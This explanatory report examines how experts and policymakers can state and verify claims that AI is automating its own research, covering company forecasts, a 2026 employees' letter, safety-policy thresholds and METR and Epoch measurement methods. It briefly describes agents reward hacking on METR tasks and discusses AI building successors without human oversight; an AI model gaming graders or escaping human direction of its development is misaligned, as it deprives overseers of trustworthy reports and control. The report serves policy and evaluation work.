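# How Experts and Policymakers Can Debate and Verify Claims of Recursive Self-Improvement in AI

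## What recursive self-improvement is and who says it is near

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems develop their own successors, which then do the same, with little or no human work. It is the most advanced form of AI research automation, the use of AI to do some or all of the work of AI research and development. Engineers at the leading AI companies already hand much of their programming to AI, and leaders at some of those companies expect to automate the rest of AI research and development by about 2028. If they are right, AI could soon improve faster than governments can respond, but a government that acted on a mistaken forecast could needlessly hold back a useful technology.

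### Good's argument

The idea of recursive self-improvement predates the AI industry and was described in 1965 by I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that this would cause an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and he called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

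An intelligence explosion, as the term is now used, is progress that keeps getting faster because each improvement in AI speeds up the next. Salvaggio (2026) writes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the term "recursive self-improvement" came into wide use later, through the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Good's argument is about what would follow if someone built an ultraintelligent machine. Good also thought it more probable than not that one would be built within the twentieth century, and SuperintelligenceRecord, a website that tracks AI predictions, lists that prediction as closed and incorrect. The argument does not depend on that date. A weaker point is the step from "better machines" to "explosion", which assumes that each round of improvement is not much harder than the one before.

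Company leaders now rely on a less demanding version of recursive self-improvement, in which AI has to be good at AI development but does not have to beat people at everything. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described it at Davos in January 2026, according to a World Economic Forum transcript. In his description, a company builds models that are good at coding and AI research, uses them to produce the next generation sooner, and repeats the process. Amodei added that AI cannot speed up every part of the loop, and gave chip manufacturing and model training time as examples.

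### The work that AI would have to take over

A model such as Claude or Google's Gemini gets its abilities from training, in which the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts its internal numbers until it responds well. Training compute, the amount of calculation this takes, depends on how many specialised chips the developer uses and how long they run. Frontier models, the most capable of their day, need so much compute that no developer can test every idea at full size.

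Research is therefore a cycle of small tests. Researchers choose an idea, for example that removing duplicate documents from the training data will make a model learn more from the same compute. They design an experiment, perhaps with two small models that differ only in their data, and decide how to compare them. Running the experiment means writing code, getting time on the chips and restarting jobs that crash. Researchers then analyze whether any gain was real or due to luck, and whether it will hold in a model a thousand times larger. They use the results to help choose the next idea.

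*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, divides this work into engineering and research. Engineering is writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research is deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next. Research calls for research taste, which is skill at choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. An engineer can train both of the small models above correctly and still waste a month if the question wasn't worth asking. Favaro and Clark report that Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still falls well short of them in choosing goals.

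Outsiders follow such abilities mostly through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. SWE-bench, for instance, gives a model the code of a real software project and a real bug report, and counts the task as solved if the model's fix passes the project's own tests. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) reports that the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% in 2026. That is a large gain in engineering, but it is weak evidence about research taste, because no comparable automated test can check whether a research question was a good one.

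### Who expects what, and when

IFP, a think tank in Washington, cites statements by the leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic that predict full automation of AI research and development in 2028. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", and that it aims to have an automated "researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A person still has to define the task, which requires research taste. OpenAI also said that rapid recursive self-improvement is not necessarily an outcome to pursue.

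The most often quoted forecast comes from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In May 2026 he put the chance of AI research and development with no human involvement at 60% or more by the end of 2028. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* gives a second figure, 30% by 2027. Clark did not expect fully automated research in 2026, but thought a model well behind the frontier might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two.

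Clark argues that paradigm-changing ideas, such as the transformer (the design behind today's frontier language models), arrive years apart. In between, the field advances as researchers scale up part of a working system, fix what breaks and repeat. He says most of this work is engineering, which AI now does very well, so even an uncreative AI could push the field forward, though more slowly than one with ideas of its own. But he thinks AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas, and he says it is unclear how much of research, as opposed to engineering, it can automate. In the ten years since AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, made its celebrated "Move 37", no more impressive flash of machine insight has taken its place, which Clark counts as a mild point against his forecast.

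Clark's 60% forecast is for a system that "could plausibly" build its own successor. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported it as a 60% chance of a model fully training its successor, which is a stronger claim. Anthropic's own position is milder than either. Favaro and Clark wrote in June that recursive self-improvement has not arrived and "is not inevitable". They described three futures: progress stalls, AI does most of the work while people set the direction, or AI builds its successors by itself. They thought a stall was unlikely and that the evidence pointed towards the second future. This is compatible with Clark's 60%, since the second future could turn into the third by 2028, but Clark's essay and the June piece give different impressions of what Anthropic expects.

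Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, was more doubtful at the same Davos session. He said it remained to be seen whether the loop could "actually close without a human in the loop". He could see self-improvement working in coding and mathematics, where a program can quickly verify an answer. But checking a prediction in chemistry or physics may need a laboratory experiment, and robots and other hardware would slow the loop further. He also thought it much harder to come up with a question or a hypothesis than to solve a problem somebody else has posed, and suspected that one or two ingredients were still missing. He did not call any of this impossible. AI research itself doesn't fit neatly on either side of his division, because a machine can check the code at once, but the value of an idea may become clear only after an expensive training run.

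DeepMind's message sounded different by November. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over the laboratory in August, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind its growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). But he was using the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next model. 羅 (2026), in *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良*, a Taiwanese report on the same interview, adds that he said Google would not fully withdraw human oversight. Hassabis had been talking about a loop with no human in it, so the two do not necessarily disagree.

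Companies and journalists often use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. ABC News found that some leading companies apply the term to any use of AI feedback to improve models, while others reserve it for a fully autonomous process. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) used it in a third sense, for models that keep learning after their release. Recursive self-improvement has existed for years by the loosest definition, but nobody has demonstrated it by the strictest.

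### The employees' letter of July 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned of a real risk that AI capabilities would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems, and said that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask for a pause. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reprints the statement.

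The number of signatures depends on the date, because the list kept growing. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the list made on the first day, with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) put the total above 1,200 a day later, and the programmer and blogger Simon Willison saw 1,324 on August 2. The signatories included Amodei, Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

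According to IFP, the letter makes three claims without specifically justifying any of them: that the companies are close to fully automating AI research and development, that this would bring serious risks, and that building the option to slow down is a good response. The signatures are decent evidence that many people with inside knowledge are worried, but they don't show much about how close automation is, because someone who thinks it is ten years off could still want the option to slow down in place. In its statement of support, quoted by thezvi, OpenAI gives no date for when pacing will be needed, only "at some point in the future."

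### What the sceptics object to

Public objections to these claims are of two kinds, and it helps to keep them apart, because different evidence would answer them.

Some critics doubt Anthropic's motives. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, that he did not think Anthropic was sincere when its June essay called for the option of a coordinated slowdown. He believed that Amodei wanted to continue at full speed, and he saw "zero chance" of a slowdown in any case, since Elon Musk, for one, would never agree. Stokel-Walker also wrote that such announcements can look like business strategy to sceptics, among whom the article includes Mark Riedl, a professor of computing at the Georgia Institute of Technology. On this view, they are a way to draw regulators' attention to the frontier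 while Anthropic races towards it. These objections concern Anthropic's sincerity and whether its proposal is workable, so AI could still be about to automate AI research even if they are entirely correct.

Other critics doubt the substance of the claims. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that a kind of recursive self-improvement is nothing new, because developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. He said attempts to have models train and improve other models have brought minor gains but no big creative leaps. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in the phrase is. The question is fair because, in a laboratory where people choose the goals and models write the code, it is the laboratory as a whole that improves.

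Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, criticises the companies but believes that they are getting close to full autonomy. He says their attempt to reach it is probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

### Why the claims are hard to check

Outsiders have trouble deciding who is right because the evidence is private, the people making the claims stand to gain or lose by them, and each claim is partly about the future.

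Anthropic concedes that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this takes direct evidence from inside the companies. The public evidence conflicts. IFP reports that Anthropic's benchmarking puts its recent Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI, an independent research group, saw no recent speed-up in its own data as of August 2026. Even evaluators with inside access cannot always publish their evidence. When the evaluation organisation METR estimated Anthropic's acceleration in November, Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful. A company can have honest reasons for such redactions, since details of how it works faster could help its rivals do the same, but they leave readers unable to check the estimate.

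Companies can have a financial interest in making these claims. Anthropic published its June essay days after it confidentially filed for a stock market listing, and soon after investors valued it at close to $1 trillion. By November, Salvaggio writes, it was aiming for $1.4 trillion. Kavukcuoglu's remarks about faster releases came a few months after a restructuring that followed model delays and prominent departures (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Claims of rapid self-improvement can attract investors and give a company more influence over policy, but a company that warns of losing control over its own products also invites regulation. A company's interest in the outcome is therefore a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

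No finding available today can refute a forecast that gives something a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2028. Even if it hasn't happened by then, that would prove little, because a forecaster who gives 60% expects to be wrong four times in ten. Other methods give different dates. A simple METR model that IFP cites, for example, projects that AI will do more than 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032. IFP adds that full automation might only keep progress on its current trend, so a correct date would not settle how fast progress will be. Nearer forecasts are easier to check. In January 2026 Amodei thought that models might be six to twelve months from doing "most, maybe all" of a software engineer's work from start to finish. That window closes in January 2027, and anyone scoring the forecast will first have to decide what counts as most of the work.

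## Stating a claim so that it can be checked

People who argue about whether AI is improving itself often turn out to be arguing about different claims. Five of them run together in public debate:

1. AI does much of the work of AI research and development (the share claim).
2. Researchers get more done with AI than they would without it (the uplift claim).
3. A company's models are improving faster than they used to (the acceleration claim).
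4. AI can do the whole job without people, from choosing experiments to training the finished model (the full-automation claim).
5. Each generation of AI builds the next one faster, even if the company gets no more compute (the self-acceleration claim).

The claims become more demanding down the list, and evidence for one of them is often too weak to support the next.

### Why one claim can be true and the next false

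If an engineer lets AI write all of the code and spends the time saved on checking it, the share claim would be true but the uplift claim would not. AI also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Those fixes count in full towards Claude's share of the code, but they didn't save four years, because no one would have spent four years on them.

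Uplift is how many times as much work a person gets done with AI as without it, and it depends heavily on what counts as work. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, a figure the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". When it polled 130 research staff in March, their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would without it. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

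Even a large uplift produces a much smaller increase in the speed at which models improve. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that models improve through more training compute and better algorithms, and faster researchers only help with the algorithms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, gives a simplified example. Suppose a company normally triples its compute and makes its algorithms three times as efficient each year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. If compute still only triples, the algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

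Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experiment compute matter equally, so if compute stays the same, the pace of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. Tripling the pace would then take nine times the labour. Her own range is four to nine times, but she raises her estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, though she calls this very uncertain. By the same model, if a company's staff each did four times as much work, its algorithmic progress would be twice as fast, and its models would improve only about one and a half times as fast.

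Faster progress does not require full automation either. In November 2026, Anthropic expected its rate of progress to double. Yet according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the safety document released with the model) that the model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers.

AI that could do the whole job might still not make progress faster from one generation to the next if each improvement were harder to find than the last. The self-acceleration claim assumes fixed compute because a company that buys more chips every year may progress faster for that reason alone.

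A later claim of the five can be true without all the earlier ones. A company can make its models improve faster by buying chips, without any help from AI. Favaro and Clark also argue that progress could compound while people still choose its direction. If so, the loop might speed up before anyone has automated all of it.

### What a checkable version includes

Anyone who wants a claim to be checkable has to give a unit, a baseline period, a comparison without AI, a scope, a date and an observation that would refute the claim.

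The baseline is easy to get wrong. Favaro and Clark's June essay says in one place that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code as in 2021–2025, and in another that the typical engineer merges eight times as much as in 2024. Output per engineer was already climbing in 2025, so the two baselines should give somewhat different multiples. Comparing with an earlier period also doesn't isolate the effect of AI. A company that works twice as fast as it did in 2024 may have hired more people and bought more chips since then, so it has to estimate how fast it would be working now if its staff had no AI.

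The table applies this to each of the five claims. Each claim also needs a date, either the month a measurement describes or the day somebody will score a forecast. A capabilities index (third row) is a single score that combines many benchmarks.

| Claim | Unit | Comparison | Scope | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | Share of tasks, weighted by the hours a person would need | The same tasks in a named earlier month, before AI did them | A list that includes research as well as coding | An audit puts AI's share below the stated figure |
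| Uplift | Finished work of equal quality per person per week | Similar staff doing similar tasks without AI in the same months, and the uplift in a named earlier period | Named teams and kinds of work | Staff with AI finish no more than staff without it |
| Acceleration | Points per year on a named capabilities index | The rate in a stated earlier period, and the rate that extra chips and staff would explain | One company's models, including unreleased ones | The index rises at its old rate, or chips and staff explain the rise |
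| Full automation | Quality and cost of the successor model | A human team without AI, using the same compute, and the last model that people built | Every step, including choosing goals and repairing failures | People have to step in, or the successor is worse |
| Self-acceleration | Time taken by each improvement of equal size | The previous improvement, with the same compute and no AI gains in between | Several generations in a row | Improvements take as long as before, or longer |

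Consider a headline such as "AI writes 80% of our code, so self-improvement is near". The number comes from Anthropic, which did not draw that conclusion from it. The headline joins a share claim to a forecast of full automation, and each half needs its own version:

- In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is false if an auditor with access to the code finds a lower share, using a published rule for code that Claude and a person both worked on.
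- By December 31, 2028, a Claude model will train a successor that beats it on a named capabilities index. It will use no more compute than Anthropic spent on the older model, and nobody will choose experiments, write code or repair failed runs. This is false if no such run has succeeded by that date.

The date in the forecast is Clark's, and "near" could mean another date as long as the speaker names it. Separating the two halves of the claim shows that the word "so" is unsupported, because the second half doesn't follow from the first. An AI that writes most of the code might still be poor at choosing experiments, and might not even have made research much faster. According to the investment platform Webull, Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that Claude produced a "large majority" of its merged production code. In the same report, the company said it did not yet believe that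 its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, although it had become less confident in that judgment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models.

The forecast also has a weakness, because a company may be able to automate everything and choose not to. *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (凤凰网, 2026) is a Chinese news site's translation of part of Anthropic's share prospectus. By that account, Anthropic does not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if this becomes technically possible, and it is considering a policy change to keep people in charge. If Anthropic holds to that, the run in the forecast will never take place, whatever Claude can do. A claim about ability therefore needs a test that the company would agree to run, such as having Claude build a small model under supervision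 but without help.

### What the "self" refers to

The word "self" raises a problem of scope. Salvaggio argues that what a system can do depends on what one counts as part of it. In any improvement loop, something must supply the signal that separates better from worse, and an automated loop works only as well as the signal that replaces human judgement. A program can supply that signal for code and mathematics, but Salvaggio says today's models cannot produce equally good signals for every part of their own design.

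An Anthropic experiment from April 2026 shows how hard it is to define the "self" in a claim of self-improvement. Agents running on Claude studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours. The agents designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric. If the "self" is the group of agents, it therefore had human help, and widening it to include the people who wrote the rubric would mean that AI did not do the whole job.

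Salvaggio's objection applies to the full-automation and self-acceleration claims, because both are about a system that works without outside help. It doesn't apply to the other three, because a company can measure its code, its staff's output or its models' progress without deciding what the "self" is. The objection doesn't show that full automation is impossible. Anyone claiming full automation can answer it by listing what is inside the system (the model, its software tools, the graders, the chips) and what people still supply.

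Salvaggio also makes a testable prediction. He expects a closed loop to run short of variety, because its agents are copies with the same training and tend to converge on the same tasks. If he is right, improvements should shrink over successive rounds unless people bring in new ideas. That pattern would count against self-acceleration under any definition of the "self".

### The thresholds in company policies

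Some AI companies have committed in writing to take action when the automation of AI research reaches a stated level. These thresholds are the closest the companies have come to making checkable claims.

Anthropic's current threshold, set out in version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, can be met in two ways. One is full automation, meaning that its models could "fully substitute for" every research scientist and engineer it employs, at a competitive cost, which the policy takes to mean within a factor of five.

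The other is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". Anthropic compares this rate with both the rate it would expect and "the fastest rate of extended progress" (over at least three model generations) it has observed, in each case "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D". It must also be "plausible that this doubling is substantially attributable to the automation" of research or engineering, and not to other factors such as headcount or compute, so that continuing the trend "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration".

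This is an acceleration claim with a forecast of further acceleration, though that became clear only after revision. An earlier version referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic (2026) explained in April that readers could have taken this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which would have made it an uplift claim. The new wording specifies what has to double but drops the baseline years. It also gives no index for "aggregate capabilities" and leaves unclear whether the progress is Anthropic's or the whole industry's. The word "plausible" also sets a low bar, since a critic would have to show that AI could not reasonably account for much of the doubling, which is much harder than showing that nobody has proved it does.

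OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its impact is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with those researchers' 2024 baseline. It reaches "Critical" if it is "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)", and either of two indicators is enough to show this. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a model "causing a generational model improvement", such as from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months".

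OpenAI's "High" threshold is an uplift claim. Its "Critical" threshold is nominally a claim of full automation, but the lagging indicator for it measures acceleration, so OpenAI could declare recursive self-improvement while people were still doing part of the work. OpenAI also requires more acceleration than Anthropic does. A company whose models improved three times as fast as before because of AI would be well past Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration but well short of OpenAI's fivefold one. OpenAI's lagging indicator is easier to check than its much vaguer leading indicator because it has a baseline year and an example of the unit. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique on the forum site GreaterWrong, objects that OpenAI gives no criterion for distinguishing a "superhuman research-scientist" from today's models, which already surpass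 people at some narrow tasks.

OpenAI may soon change these definitions. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that a new framework was coming, though OpenAI's September 1 post, *Path to Astra*, still linked to the April 2025 version. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI in November rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement and its sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol, below that level. OpenAI therefore publicly claims a large uplift for its researchers, but not full automation.

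The two companies also attach different consequences to their thresholds. Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for signs of trouble, to pursue ambitious security research, and to publish risk reports that outsiders review. OpenAI says that at "Critical" it will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. A company that must stop work when it meets a threshold has a strong reason to conclude that it hasn't met it, so OpenAI's vaguer wording matters more than it would if the threshold only required record-keeping.

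### When a company meets its threshold by expecting to

Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing is a test case for the words "observe or expect". Zinner compared three versions of it. In the first, on October 26, 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that such a delay had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. It based the statement about the threshold on internal estimates and its expectations for coming models, and said that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

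On November 10 Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. It also removed the sentence about current models. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic judged that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the system card covers a single model, while the November 10 statement is about where the company's research is heading.

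A good reason to let a company act on what it expects is that the research behind a better benchmark score is finished before anyone can measure the improvement. A company that waited for proof of a doubling might already be working at the new speed without the safeguards meant for it. Anthropic admits that it has missed an acceleration before.

Outsiders can check an observation much more easily than an expectation. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". Anyone with access to its data could dispute that figure, and some people did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put recent progress at about twice the earlier rate, and after reading it, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Better measurements could settle this disagreement.

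Nobody outside Anthropic can have the same argument about the November 10 decision because, as Zinner points out, Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. METR lists "forecasts of metrics for future models" among the material that redactions kept it from publishing. If the next few models improve at the old rate, Anthropic can reply that it meant later ones, or that its expectation was reasonable at the time.

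Anthropic could act early and still make its expectation checkable. It would have to write down the score it expects on a named index by a given date, and the score that would show it was wrong. If publishing those numbers would help competitors, it could leave a sealed forecast with an outside evaluator, who would open it on that date and say publicly whether it was right.

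## Measuring AI research ability from outside the companies

Outsiders cannot observe research inside Anthropic or OpenAI, but they can test the models these companies release. They can compare models with skilled people on timed tasks, combine benchmark scores into an index, give a model a research question to answer alone, or measure how much faster people work with AI help. These methods provide evidence about the uplift, acceleration and full-automation claims. They cannot settle the share claim, because only the company can count how much of its own work AI does. Self-acceleration is almost as hard to test, because an outsider would have to know how much compute and AI help went into each generation of models.

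### How METR calculates a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR introduced the measure in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person took two hours and another took eight, it counts as a four-hour task.
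2. An AI agent, which is a model equipped with software tools so that it can work through many steps, attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and people review any that look like reward hacking, where the agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task properly.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%.

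The curve is a logistic curve on a logarithmic scale of time. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, its predicted chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives exactly one half. Suppose that *h* is four hours and *k* is 1. The agent then has a 67% chance on a two-hour task and a 33% chance on an eight-hour task. It reaches 80% only on tasks of one hour, so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon.

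The four hours in a four-hour horizon are the time people need for a task, not the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR times people who are new to the task, and an employee who knows the project might need much less than four hours, so a four-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the agent can do half a day of an employee's job. The tasks are also cleaner than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when the scoring covers the overall quality of the work, not just whether it passes a program's tests.

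The trend in time horizons matters more than any single value when judging a claim of acceleration. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), a revision of the measure, found that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every 196 days from 2019 onwards, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024. This looks like acceleration, but METR's older tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days from 2023, and METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Someone who compared the 165-day and 131-day figures could therefore mistake an effect of the new tasks for faster progress in AI.

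Task difficulty also does not rise steadily with task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's revised estimates put GPT-4's horizon at about three and a half minutes and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, at an hour. The similar difficulty of 2- to 30-minute tasks could explain some of the fast growth between those two models, but not the growth since.

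Even a real acceleration in time horizons would not show that AI was the cause, since companies may simply have bought more chips.

### Why long horizons are hard to measure

METR estimated in early 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR calculates such intervals by repeating the calculation on many random resamples of its tasks and attempts to see how much the result varies. The top of this interval is about six and a half times the bottom, which is nearly a year of progress if horizons double every 131 days. The estimate was therefore too imprecise to tell whether the model was a few months ahead of the trend or behind it.

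METR has to see an agent fail to find where its success curve falls to 50%. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the length of the other 26. An agent that completes most of the long tasks leaves very few failures to fit the curve to, so a handful of results can move the estimate by many hours. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

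Adding long tasks makes the estimates more precise. In January, METR (2026) still reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. After METR roughly doubled the number of long tasks, the estimate rose to 5 hours 20 minutes and the upper end of the interval fell to about 12 hours. But long tasks are expensive to build. To time three people on a 40-hour task, METR would have to pay for up to 120 hours of skilled work, and might still get no usable completion time if all three failed.

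The human times are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Trends are therefore safer to cite than individual horizons, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, in which case the doubling time could be wrong too.

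In its November update, METR warned that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, presented results from a new set of evaluations of public models. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgment. For example, when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

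More tasks of the existing kind would make it possible to measure higher levels of ability, but they would not test research taste. Testing taste requires human graders, who are slow and can disagree.

### Combining benchmarks into one index

Another way to deal with the ceiling is a capabilities index, whose makers can add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) puts many benchmarks on a single scale so that people can compare models over time. A simple average would not work because developers test their models on different benchmarks, and 60% on a very hard benchmark may take more ability than 90% on an easy one.

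The usual solution is item-response theory, a statistical method that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability, *A*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a steepness, *s*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduce all the known scores. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. If an old model was tested only on benchmark X, a new model only on Y, and a third model on both, the third model's results show how much harder Y is than X, and therefore how far apart the old and new models are in ability.

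The scale has two weaknesses for judging acceleration. Its points have no natural meaning, so a claim that progress has gone from 10 to 20 points a year depends partly on how the statistical model spaces them. Also, a benchmark that most frontier models have nearly mastered does little to distinguish them, so the top of the scale can depend on a few hard tests.

Epoch AI's public data showed no recent speed-up in August 2026, while Anthropic's internal index did show one. Both could be right, because a public index follows the best released model from any company. One company could speed up without moving the public trend if it was catching up with its rivals or had not released its best models.

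Scores have gone up since then. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it took first place with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162, as Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, now lead the index. These scores don't show whether progress has accelerated. To show that, we would need to compare the points gained per year before and after a stated date, and a few months of releases are not enough to distinguish a steeper trend from one unusually good model.

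A single score also doesn't show which abilities have improved. GPT-6 Astra had a higher overall score than Fable 5.1. On Lee's separate scales for mathematics and software engineering, Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software, three points behind Fable 5.1. Software makes up most of the work of AI engineering, so anyone using an index as evidence of AI research automation should also ask for the software score.

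Epoch AI has also tested whether models with high scores can do real jobs. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong (2026) ran a later round with six models, including the two at the top of the index, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Epoch AI does not build frontier models, so these results are only indirect evidence about AI research, but they are a good reason not to treat a high index score as proof that a model can replace a researcher.

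### Setting AI an open research question

The full-automation claim needs a more direct test, in which AI has to come up with something new. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which Epoch AI published in October 2026, Owen and Bye asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

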